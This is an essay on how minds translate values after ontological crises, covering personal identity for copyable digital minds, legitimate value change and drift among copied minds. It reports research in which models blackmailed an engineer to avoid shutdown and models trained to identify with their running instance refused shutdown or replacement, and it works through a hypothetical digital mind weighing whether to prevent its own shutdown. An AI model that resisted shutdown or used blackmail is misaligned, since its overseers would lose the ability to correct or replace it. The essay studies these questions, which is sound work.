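The models didn't entirely ignore the sponsor's promise, though they may have treated it as fiction. When the sponsor planned to fund something harmful, their work got worse, winning only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this drop could reflect trained reluctance more than concern about the outcome. A person who ranked one outcome far above another, and believed that good work would lead to it, would presumably try harder. If a model's ranking has no such effect, a translation that preserved the ranking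 perfectly might preserve very little of what guides the model's conduct.

### Training that reaches new situations

Researchers can also try to give a model a value and test how widely the model applies it. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another model played six people with profiles drawn from US census data. On questions left out of training, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. These questions drew on the same pool of 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the test was fairly easy.

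*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to stop the company's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across three such tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas, which lowered its rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. New examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3 percent, or 1 percent with more data. Finally, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which a human faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations were much less like the tests, but they brought the same improvement with 3 million tokens (the pieces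 of words that models process) instead of 85 million. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 percent.

Training on close imitations of the tests also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations. The model trained to give advice did best on a broad measure of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included imitations of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have concluded that both models had learned the same value.

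In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Few of these had anything to do with blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate comparison, similar improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't fully understand why these methods work, and they acknowledge their tests cover a limited set of situations.

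Some findings suggest that a value can attach to the wrong thing. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Its good conduct was partly tied to the name, as the robot's concern might be tied to gear A rather than to the gear's job. Even after reading about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

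A model's earlier reading can also affect which value it learns from training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about a specification of their intended behaviour before the usual training by example. Two models then trained on identical examples could adopt different values if they had read different specifications, because the examples alone did not determine the value and concepts acquired earlier did. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a value's meaning depends on the model of the world around it, but the researchers supplied the concepts first and did not replace them afterwards.

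Success of this kind seems to be the exception. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the large differences between methods that Kutasov and colleagues found.

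Lindsey also reported that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers who read a model's written reasoning may miss what led to a decision. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore turned towards methods that examine a model's internal activity. Such methods might one day distinguish between the four explanations for the robot's behaviour by showing whether, before it saw the diagram, the robot represented its goal as gear A or as the driving gear. Mazeika and colleagues took a small step in this direction by predicting models' preferences from their internal activity. In larger models, these predictions were almost as accurate as those of the fitted utilities. But activity that predicts a choice may not cause it, and to find out, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the model then chose differently.

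## Self-concern and equality when minds can be copied

Self-concern depends on what counts as the same person. People rarely have to decide this, because each has one body and one mind. Wei Dai expected that to change if minds could run as software.

### Keeping the old model and patching it

In a post on ontological crises in humans, Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, simple physics and a little psychology, and its utility function is defined over those objects. A prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function takes objects with shapes and colours as input, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot crashes.

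Dai thought that people's values also depend on an outdated model of the world, one whose basic contents are Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. Physics has no such categories. In the everyday model, the amount of pain someone feels is a basic property of that person. Being selfish only requires treating the thing labelled Self differently from everything else, whereas an AI that modelled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of itself.

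People can still function after learning physics because they keep their old model of the world and add physics to it for particular purposes. A doctor can work out a dose of morphine from its chemistry without deciding which movements of particles constitute pain. Dai called this rather clever. It also led Dai to doubt that losing faith in God is a severe ontological crisis, since the believer keeps the same model and only removes God from it.

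The patches work as long as everything people meet fits one of the three categories. Dai doubted that the patches would work for people who have vast numbers of copies, run on strange hardware or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries. If one mind becomes two, physics provides no formula for deciding which of them should get the label Self.

### Four readings of "survive"

Suppose a digital mind called Iris wants to survive. She has always run on one computer in Oslo, and nobody has ever copied, paused or edited her. At noon her company copies her to a computer in Lima. At one o'clock it switches off the Oslo computer and erases it. Whether Iris gets what she wanted depends on what "survive" means.

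- **The running process.** Iris survives if the process in Oslo keeps running.
- **Psychological continuity.** Iris survives if some later mind carries on from her present memories, intentions and character.
- **Any copy.** Iris survives if there is a copy of her, however long ago someone made it.
- **The lineage.** Iris survives if there is a mind that developed from hers, however much it has changed.

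Before noon, all four readings gave the same answer in every case. While the Oslo process ran, it carried on her memories and was the only copy of her and the only member of her lineage. If it had stopped for good, nothing would have survived on any reading. So Iris cannot use the old cases to choose between the readings. The agreement is slightly less complete for humans, because severe dementia can destroy a person's memory and character while the brain stays alive, and families already disagree about whether the patient is still the person they knew.

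After noon, the readings recommend different plans.

| Reading | What Iris in Oslo should do | If the shutdown comes a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | Try to prevent the shutdown, since the copy is no help | The same |
| Psychological continuity | Send Lima her memories of the last hour | Send a year of memories, or lose a year of her life |
| Any copy | Make sure the copy in Lima is safe | The same |
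| Lineage | Make sure that Lima or some successor continues | The same, even if the company has retrained Lima beyond recognition |

The choice matters just as much to a mind that wants to stop existing. Switching off one computer is enough to end it if survival requires that the original process keep running, but if the mind survives in any copy, someone must also delete every backup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that digital people might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded.

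### Parfit on why identity is not what matters

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a machine that destroys his body on Earth while recording the state of every cell, then builds an exact replica on Mars. Many people regard this as a fast way to travel. He then imagined a new scanner that leaves him alive but fatally damages his heart. For a few days he can talk on a screen to his replica, who promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book. In this case it seems obvious that the replica is someone else and that Parfit is about to die, but he argued that his prospect is still about as good as ordinary survival.

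Parfit's main argument concerns a different operation, which *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* calls "My Division". Surgeons transplant one half of his brain into each of his two brothers' bodies, and each half is enough to preserve his memories and character. If only one transplant succeeded, he would survive, since people have survived with half a brain. It would be odd if the success of the second transplant killed him. But the two resulting people could live on opposite sides of the world and one day play tennis without recognising each other, so they are not one person. There is also no reason why he should be one of them rather than the other.

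Parfit concluded that if he divided into two people, he would be neither of them, and that this hardly matters. His relation to each would contain everything that ordinary survival contains, and the only problem would be that there are two of them. Someone who regards division as death is treating two successors as if there were none. For Parfit, psychological continuity is what matters, and it can hold between one person and several successors, whereas identity can't.

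On this view, Iris can know everything about her situation without knowing whether the mind in Lima "is" her. Parfit compared such questions with asking whether the French Socialist Party ceased to exist when it split in 1881. Once someone knows who joined which new party, there may be nothing more to find out. Bostrom and Shulman likewise think a mind moved from one computer to another can get what it wants from survival.

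Critics have questioned several steps in Parfit's argument, including his claim that an unusual cause of continuity is no worse than the normal one. He compared this to artificial eyes, which would be no worse than natural ones if they let a person see. One objection, from lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, is that causes sometimes matter a great deal. We care whether someone says a kind thing out of love or only to avoid hurting our feelings, and Parfit gave no reason to compare survival with eyesight rather than with kind words. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it has less force for Iris. Even in Oslo, her computer kept her going by constantly copying data from one part of its memory to another, so it is hard to say what the normal cause of her survival was.

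Bernard Williams raised a deeper difficulty, which Pomona College's *Parfit’s Teletransporter Notes for November 20* summarise. It seems impossible to believe that there is no fact about whether I will have some future person's experiences. If someone is going to be in pain tomorrow, it seems that either I will feel it or I won't. Parfit responded by imagining a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo. The patient is Parfit at one end of the series and a replica of Garbo at the other. If there is always a fact about who will wake up, then somewhere in between a few cells determine whether Parfit survives, and nobody could discover where. Parfit found this harder to believe than the idea that the question sometimes has no answer.

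Iris could not settle the matter by experiment either. The mind in Lima will remember Oslo and may sincerely report that she survived, but a new person with Iris's memories would report the same thing.

Other critics accept Parfit's account of what people are but reject his practical conclusions. Drawing on Kant, they argue that someone deciding what to do has good reason to set the theory aside. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) argues that these replies fail. The replies would in any case be harder to apply after copying. If Iris had planned to write a book, both copies would have that plan, and they would have to agree on which one should carry it out.

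W. V. O. Quine doubted this method because he thought that asking what "same person" requires in unprecedented circumstances assumes the words have more force than our past needs have given them. Parfit replied that the cases reveal strong beliefs about ourselves and not just about words. But those beliefs are unstable. Parfit found it easier to believe that the replica is him when the scanner destroys the original first than when the two lives overlap. In his story, his wife, who has used the machine many times, grins at his nervousness. A mind that had moved between computers for years might come to value psychological continuity, while one that first learned about copying by talking to its own replica might come to value the running process. They would then know the same facts but have different values, so their choice of reading would fail the test that the choice should not depend on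 the order of learning.

### Teaching models what "I" means

Language models already run in many copies, and researchers can train them to adopt different readings of "I". In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of five models to identify with their weights (the numbers learned in training), running instance, model family, goal or preferences. The 1,200 short dialogues used to train each version defined what "I" referred to and when it would end. They contained no wishes or value judgements, such as that ending would be bad.

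The researchers then proposed shutting the model down, deleting its weights and giving its work to a substitute. The substitute was either an identical copy running elsewhere or an unrelated model that could do the job equally well. In a separate test, they asked whether an identical copy was the model itself.

| What the model identified with | Said an identical copy was itself | Accepted shutdown in favour of a copy | Accepted shutdown in favour of an unrelated model |
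|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The models trained to identify with their running instance refused almost any replacement, as Iris would if she thought the copy in Lima was no help to her. The others usually accepted shutdown if a copy would continue. So how a model defines itself can determine whether it objects to being replaced.

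The answers in the first column are close to what the training dialogues stated, so the choices about shutdown are more interesting. But those choices were answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. A model may simply have worked out what an entity of the kind described would say. Still, before training, the models hardly ever said that an identical copy was the model itself, and most of the training reversed that view. The untrained models were also slightly more willing to make way for an unrelated model than for a copy.

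### One vote per mind

Equality splits in a similar way. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters must choose between a park and a road, and 600 prefer the park while 400 prefer the road. The night before the election, a road supporter who runs as software makes a million copies of himself. If every mind has a vote, the road wins by 1,000,400 to 600.

Until then, "one person, one vote" had served at least two purposes. It gave a say to everyone who lived under the town's decisions, and it stopped anyone from gaining influence by buying extra votes. Nobody had to choose between these purposes, because nobody could create new voters overnight.

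Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest asking what we would accept if humans had the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict reproduction. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change would make the creator share his vote with his copies. In the town, the million and one minds would then have one vote between them, and the park would win by 600 to 400.

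That seems right on the morning after the copying, when they all have the same opinions, but much less fair twenty years later, when they have different jobs, friends and political views. A million people would then have almost no say in the laws they live under. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes this kind of wrong through Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind like an adult human's, who has to follow society's rules but cannot vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord.

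Sharing a vote also seems to conflict with a principle that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, that two beings who differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. They answer in later work that equal status need not mean equal treatment, and that a society might limit the political power of illegal copies to discourage people from making them. Such a limit would protect the other voters but penalise the copies for something their creator did.

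The rule also would not stop someone from generating a million new minds that were not copies of anyone and so had no original whose vote they could share. Bostrom and Shulman concluded that once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, societies must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. A waiting period before new minds could vote would be a compromise between the two purposes, although someone willing to wait could still create enough voters to decide an election.

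Distributing money raises the same problem. If a government divided a basic income equally among humans and a rapidly growing population of digital minds, each share could fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spent the money where it did the most good, most would go to the digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

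A government could reasonably count every identical copy of a mind when it tries to prevent suffering, but only one when it counts opinions. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes 100 copies of a simulated world that never diverge because they receive identical inputs. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If they are right, pain in all 100 worlds is 100 times as bad as pain in one. But the 100 copies of any one inhabitant would always vote the same way, so it would be odd to give them 100 votes.

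Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI that can't feel anything could still be a person if it had a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life. They don't think any current system qualifies. But a system that did could split into many duplicates and merge them again, and they see no clear answer to how many people it would contain. They therefore reject simply extending existing human rights to such systems and call for a new political philosophy.

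### Dai's nihilist possibility

Dai raised the possibility that no acceptable translation of our values exists. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a translation only if it followed from some principle. But evolution assembled our everyday model of the world from a jumble of rules of thumb, and there may be no principled way to map it onto physics. If other approaches to moral philosophy also failed, people would have good reason to feel that their values had lost their meaning. Dai claimed only that others had dismissed this possibility too quickly.

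In what seems the best reply, one commenter argued that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few. Many translations keep the robot collecting coins in its old house, which is enough to pass the first test. Further requirements will narrow the choice, but there is no reason to expect them to rule out every translation unless people insist that only a unique one is acceptable.

Dai could answer that picking one of many candidates is the arbitrariness people dislike. But an arbitrary choice about doubtful cases need not make the clear ones arbitrary. Nobody can show that people should start voting at 18 rather than 17 or 19, yet nobody concludes that babies should vote or that adults shouldn't. The comparison works less well for survival. A town needs some rule about who votes, and almost any reasonable one will do, but Iris wants to know whether to dread one o'clock, and she can't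 learn that from a convention. Parfit made a similar point about the operations that turn him into Garbo. We could draw a line and call everyone beyond it someone else, but it would be irrational to fear the operation just beyond the line as we fear death and welcome the one just before it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer a way to make the choice less arbitrary. They borrow the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that any principle that depends on facts rests on a deeper one that does not. "One person, one vote" depends on the fact that people are easy to count. The deeper principle might be that those who must obey the laws should have a fair say in making them. That principle would still apply after minds are copied, and it supports giving votes to copies who have diverged.

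The deeper principle also depends on who counts as "those", so the problem can return. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises Bostrom and Shulman on similar grounds. It compares their proposals to adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that the Declaration's whole ontology will not survive advanced AI and probably never described our own world well. Cohen's argument therefore helps with copies who have become clearly separate people, but not with minds that keep splitting and merging.

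### Discovery, decision or loss

Whether Iris discovers what she meant by "survive" or decides it depends on why she wanted to survive. If she wanted to finish a book and look after a friend, she can discover that the copy in Lima gives her what she wanted, because it can do both. If she instead feared that her own experience would stop, the copy may not comfort her, and adopting the "any copy" reading would replace her value with a more convenient one. That reading would also suit her company, because she would no longer object to being switched off.

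She may also have had no reason beyond the wish itself. Nothing in her life before noon distinguished the four readings, so she may have no earlier preference to discover. She would then have to decide, and could do so without betraying anything she had cared about. To avoid a mistake, she could ask the company to keep the Oslo computer running while she thought, since that would satisfy all four readings.

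The town also has to decide, and any choice will involve a loss. Its old rule gave every mind an equal vote and prevented anyone from buying an election. Once minds are cheap to make, no rule can fully do both unless the town restricts who may create new ones, which takes away a freedom parents have always had.

Copying can cause losses of this kind for individuals too. Parfit noted that if he became two people, the woman he loved would probably love both, but could not give both the undivided attention that she and he had given each other. That would be lost however we define "survive", because it depended on there being only one of him.

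## Changes an agent makes and changes made to it

Suppose Iris, the digital mind with one copy in Oslo and another in Lima, comes to care only that some copy of her survives. She may have reached this view by thinking for a month about why she wanted to live. Or her company may have written it into her overnight because it makes her easier to switch off. Her new value is the same either way, so we can't tell which happened by comparing it with her old one. But most people would object only if the company had made the change.

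### Why a limited mind has to change its values

In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) defended the first premise of an argument about what she called the value change problem. She focused on how AI systems might alter human values, but much of her argument applies to any mind that is still learning about the world.

The premise is that values are malleable, and three examples illustrate different kinds of change. Anna comes to believe that animals matter morally and gives up meat, so a new value replaces an old one. Bob values courage and comes to value compassion as well. Clara used to think that honesty meant never knowingly saying something false, and now thinks it also rules out deceiving people without lying. If she disliked lies because they mislead people, her new view preserves what she cared about.

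Ammann considers a change genuine only if it could have turned out differently. Clara might instead have decided that white lies are acceptable, or that it matters whether people are honest willingly or only from duty. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace.

Her main argument is that people start life with an incomplete model of the world. When they meet a situation that their model never contained, they can't already have an attitude to it, so they must form one. An agent in an ontological crisis is in the same position.

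One could object that only shallow values change, while deeper ones stay fixed. Someone who likes chocolate wants the yellow box they think it's in, until they learn that the box is empty. Perhaps Garry, who has come to love poetry, always wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it. Ammann answers that one can always invent a deeper value to explain a change, and that "pleasure" would have fitted whatever Garry did. This is a good reply about Garry, but it doesn't apply to the chocolate, because we can predict that the person will lose interest in an empty box.

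### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Ammann argues that some changes to a person's values are legitimate and others are not. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedures. A fair election can produce a bad government, and a fair process can likewise leave someone with bad values. She prefers to judge the process because a change of values also changes the standard the person would use to judge the result.

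Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely. He could give up on any evening, but he continues and eventually loves the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. According to Ammann, the important differences are how far each person determined the process and whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it.

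Ammann finds Finley's case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. A recommendation system shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley had no earlier interest in jazz, and the company designed the system largely to make money. But Finley could close the app much more easily than Elsa could leave the cult.

A commenter pointed out that people absorb the values of almost any group they join, often without deciding to. If that lack of choice makes a change in values doubtful, many ordinary changes are doubtful. Ammann's criterion allows for degrees, and she offered it as a starting point that she wanted to test on parenting and education. Those cases are difficult because parents shape a child's values before the child has any settled view of its own. A digital mind trained from scratch also has no earlier self for its developers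 to consult.

### Preventing a change

Ammann thinks it can also be wrong to stop people from changing their values. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a summary of her argument, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A society that kept its members from any pursuit that might change what they cared about would preserve their values but take away their say in who they became. Ammann also appeals to John Stuart Mill's case for liberty, arguing that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

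A change in values can be blocked without anyone forbidding it. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people express a value as a simple measure, such as a student's average grade, and then stop noticing what the measure leaves out. A person reading job applications might come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. An AI that scores applications by fixed criteria would reject the candidate, and the firm wouldn't learn that its criteria were wrong.

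One commenter replied that our real values are the ones we don't want to change, and that anything we are happy to revise must be a means to them. This is convincing for some values, since few parents want to be open to no longer loving their children. But people also want to come to care about things they can't yet name, and it is hard to see what fixed value that wish would serve.

Ammann makes this claim about humans and society. If it extends to digital minds, it counts against freezing the concepts of any mind that cares about its own development. Freezing those concepts keeps the mind from mistranslating its values, but it also keeps the mind from improving them.

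### Consent from an earlier self

One way to judge a change is to ask whether the earlier self agreed to it, or would have. How much that agreement is worth depends on what the earlier self could understand.

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. His doctor reported that a capable, balanced man had become fitful and profane, and that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". The change may not have lasted, since Gage later worked for years as a coach driver in Chile. But if the doctor was right, Gage could have understood a description of the man he would become, and would surely have refused to become him. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, quotes the philosopher Robert Noggle, who thought that a self normally changes by its own logic, for example in response to new information. He contrasted this with "sudden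 organic trauma", which may destroy one self and put another in its place. Even though nobody was to blame for the accident, Gage's earlier wishes would have been a good reason to reverse the injury if a surgeon had known how.

Learning to love music fits neither of Noggle's categories. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), an earlier paper by Callard, considers a student who sets out to appreciate classical music before she can fully see its value. She can't justify taking a music class by how much she enjoys the music, because she doesn't enjoy it much yet. But she senses that she is missing something and wants to hear it. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, one that stands in for the better reason she will have later. A classmate who only wants a good grade has an ordinary reason, and would skip the listening if he could get the grade without it.

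Callard uses such cases to answer a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If my new values follow from my old ones, I have only worked out what I already valued, but if they don't, something other than me seems to have produced them. Callard answers that the student takes her standards from the person she is trying to become, and she understands that person a little better as she goes on. The student can therefore consent in stages. On the first day she agrees to a few weeks of listening, and by the end of the term she knows much more about what she is agreeing to.

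Callard's description of teachers helps to distinguish the music student's case from Elsa's in the cult. The student relies on people who already love the music, but she relies on them less and less, whereas a cult has every reason to keep its members dependent. Without this distinction, giving the later self so much authority might seem to excuse the cult, since Elsa could also look back and say that she had found what she was always after.

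*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Real music students probably enjoy some of the music from the start, which makes their consent easier to understand, because they are agreeing to more of something they already like.

Some choices don't come in stages, such as the choice to have what the philosopher L. A. Paul called a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that the person learns what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and that their core preferences or goals also change. Having a child is a standard example. Prospective parents may know how likely each outcome is, but they can't give the outcomes utilities, because they don't know what life with the child will be like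 or what they will want by then. Other parents can report how satisfied they are, but they may be judging by preferences that parenthood gave them.

Prospective parents can still agree to have a child. Paul suggested that someone might choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. But parents can't agree in advance to the particular values that result, and they can't stop halfway. Parenthood therefore fails part of Ammann's criterion, although most people would call it legitimate. A commenter made a similar objection using the example of a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann granted that people may sometimes be better off committing to a change for a time. It seems that someone who knows a change is irreversible can consent to giving up the chance to turn back.

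An ontological crisis can resemble any of these cases. An agent that hears a radiation detector clicking has no more choice about the evidence than Gage had about the explosion. If an agent must adopt a complete new model at once, then like a prospective parent, it can't judge beforehand how much it will value the result. If it can try a translation on a few cases while keeping the old model, it is more like the music student.

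### A lake-keeper and her handbook

Evidence can leave an agent no reasonable choice but to change its model, yet not settle how to translate its values into the new one. The agent also needs new concepts, and whoever supplies them can steer the translation without lying.

Suppose a digital mind called Orla looks after a region's lakes and wants them to be healthy. In her model, health is a basic property that makes a lake's water clear and its fish plentiful. Every lake she has known was either clear and full of trout or green with algae and almost empty of fish. New measurements then show that no such property exists, and that separate processes control how clear the water is and how many fish there are.

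A mining company gives Orla a handbook of lake science, and everything in it is true. It groups the measurements of clarity, algae and bacteria under the name "water quality". It also lists how many species live in each lake and whether the trout are breeding, but it has no name for these facts as a group. Biologists have written another handbook with the same measurements and predictions, which groups the facts about species and breeding under the name "living community". Orla never sees the biologists' handbook. She looks in the company's handbook for the named concept that best fits her old judgements.

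| Lake | Orla's old judgement | "Water quality" | "Living community" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and full of trout | Healthy | High | High |
| Green with algae, few fish | Unhealthy | Low | Low |
| Clear, acid, no fish | None, since she had never seen one | High | Low |

The third lake lies below the mine, where acid runoff has killed the fish. Acid lakes are often very clear. Orla leaves the lake alone because she is using the company's handbook, but she would have added lime to neutralise the acid if she had been using the biologists' handbook.

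Nobody lied to Orla or edited her. She made the translation herself and could have stopped at any point, so by Ammann's criterion the change looks fairly legitimate. But she did not know she was making a choice. She could have assembled "living community" from the measurements she had, but she had no reason to try. She may not notice later either, because once she judges lakes by water quality, she has less reason to check on the trout. To have determined the change herself in any useful sense, she would have needed to know that another translation fitted her old judgements equally well.

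The company may not have meant to steer her. A chemist with no stake in the mine might have written the same handbook out of professional habit. Even a scrupulous author could not have made it neutral, since any handbook has to name some groups of measurements and leave others unnamed.

A commenter on Ammann's posts who had worked on recommendation systems proposed judging an AI's influence by the values the person would have had without it. This gives a sensible answer for Finley, who might never have watched a video about jazz, but it doesn't help with Orla, who would have no translation without any handbook.

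Orla's engineers could give each handbook to a different copy of her and compare the results. If both copies treated the acid lake, her old values or the evidence probably led them to do so. If the copies disagreed, the choice of handbook caused the difference, much as the order of learning did for the two copies of the sorter. Orla could then read both handbooks and decide for herself. The comparison would still miss any translation that nobody had thought to put in a handbook.

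### Approval before and after

Orla's approval of her translation would prove as little as the approval of Yudkowsky's indifferent agent, since she would judge the translation by water quality. Callard makes the general point that someone who holds three values and asks whether the first is really valuable will judge partly by that value. They could instead ask whether someone with only the other two values should adopt the first, but they would learn little from the answer because they aren't that person.

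If people are equally likely to approve of their new values whether a teacher or a cult instilled them, their approval is no evidence of which it was. Disapproval is more informative, because a drug addict who hates their craving, or a cult member who wishes they had never joined, objects to the change even though it has shaped their judgement.

The earlier self doesn't have this bias, but it may not understand the question. Before the new measurements, Orla could not have said whether she cared about "water quality" or "living community". An engineer could instead have asked her about a clear lake with no fish. She had never seen one, but she knew what clear water and fish were. A copy saved before the crisis might form a new preference when asked, instead of reporting an old one, as with the robot and its gears, but the company's handbook would not have influenced its answer.

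This method fails when the old concepts can't describe the new case. For example, when Daniel slept through the concert, no description would have conveyed to him what he now hears in jazz.

### Ideal advisers who disagree

A better judge might combine the earlier self's concerns with the later self's knowledge. Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton all suggested accounts of this kind. As Norlin (1995) summarises them, a person's good is roughly whatever she would choose for her own life if she fully grasped, in imagination as well as in theory, her circumstances and the lives open to her. This fully informed self is her "Ideal Advisor". Orla's Ideal Advisor would be a version of her that knew everything about lakes and had considered every candidate translation.

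The philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that such an adviser would have authority over the actual person. Norlin reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Learning everything may change the adviser so much that its advice no longer connects with those concerns.

Rosati also thought that these accounts leave out people's ideals because they identify people with their current motives. In *Featured Philosop-her*, she wrote that we care what sort of people we are and can have reasons to make ourselves into a particular sort. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that we can count a person's ideals among their motives. Even then, the adviser still has to decide what to do when an ideal conflicts with a desire.

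The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world of intricate machines that bounce patterns of light between them, and can explain only that the result is a bit like happiness. The ordinary Joe would prefer a field of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have found something precious, or he may have gone wrong somewhere. If what is valuable for Joe is whatever his ideal self would value, no independent standard could settle the matter.

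The adviser's conclusions may also depend on how it reached them. In Carlsmith's everyday example, someone meets Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads the Stoics because she loves them, and starts spending time with libertarians. If they had met someone else, they might have formed different convictions. Order could matter even for an ideal adviser with full information, which would eventually read every book. If one of the books were a novel that turns its readers into egoists, an adviser that read it first might respond differently to everything it read afterwards.

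Choosing a better way to reflect doesn't avoid the difficulty. If the agent relies on its present views about how to reflect, those views may conflict or be mistaken. If it relies on the views it would have after reflecting, it needs a way to reach them, and almost any process, including brainwashing, can produce someone who approves of it. Carlsmith considered having ten copies of himself check every step for a thousand years, but wondered why he shouldn't use a hundred copies.

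One reply is that careful reflection may lead to much the same conclusions however it proceeds, though nobody knows whether it does. Carlsmith also argued that ideal versions of himself can be useful advisers even if they disagree. Hardly any plausible version would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to that would be a mistake.

A commenter suggested that an agent proceed in small steps, with each slightly better informed self approving the next, and Carlsmith thought this reasonable. This would keep the first few steps close to what the agent already cares about. But the warehouse sorter committed itself to colour through steps that each looked harmless, so an agent using this method should also compare its latest values with its original ones.

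Carlsmith concluded that people can consult idealized versions of themselves but can't leave the decision to them. When these selves disagree, a person who chooses which to follow is partly creating their own values. This view leaves room for self-determination but gives a confused agent little guidance about what to choose.

Orla is better placed than Carlsmith because her engineers could actually give copies of her different teachers and handbooks and show her the results. If nearly all the copies decided to treat the acid lake, she would have a good reason to treat it too, unless they all shared a flaw from the start. If the copies split evenly, she would have to decide for herself, and it would matter that the mining company did not decide for her. Even then, most of the region's lakes could end up with keepers who ignore acid, simply because customers ordered more copies of those keepers.

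## Copied minds in competition

An engineer who examined the lake-keepers one at a time might find nothing to correct, even as customers' orders left more and more lakes unprotected from acid. Each keeper may have translated her values carefully, and the lakes could lose protection without any keeper changing her mind.

### Drift without a mistake

In a hypothetical case, a company runs 10,000 digital minds that all want to survive. They learn that the company can copy them, so each has to decide what "survive" means. 9,900 decide that they survive only while the process now running continues, and 100 decide that they survive if their lineage does. Both readings fit everything the minds wanted before they could be copied, so neither group has made a mistake.

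The company then offers to copy any mind that agrees. Minds that care about their lineage usually accept, because every copy makes the lineage safer. Minds that care about their running process have nothing to gain, and some refuse because a copy would compete with them for work. Suppose the lineage group therefore grows 5 percent faster in each generation, and every copy keeps the reading of the mind it came from. The ratio of lineage minds to process minds starts at 1 to 99 and then follows a simple formula:

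ratio after n generations = (1/99) × 1.05ⁿ.

The groups are equal when 1.05ⁿ reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. An advantage of 1 percent gives the same result more slowly.

| Share with the lineage reading | Generations at a 5% advantage | Generations at a 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 241 |
| 50% | 94 | 462 |
| 99% | 188 | 924 |

A 5 percent advantage takes most of a century to produce a majority if the company makes new copies once a year, but only about three months if it makes them every day.

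What the process minds lose depends on the hardware. If there is always room for more minds, all 9,900 could still be running after 188 generations, among some 960,000 lineage minds. They would be a small minority, but each would have what it wanted. If the company has room for only 10,000 minds, about 100 process minds would remain, and the company would have switched off the others, which by their own reading would not have survived.

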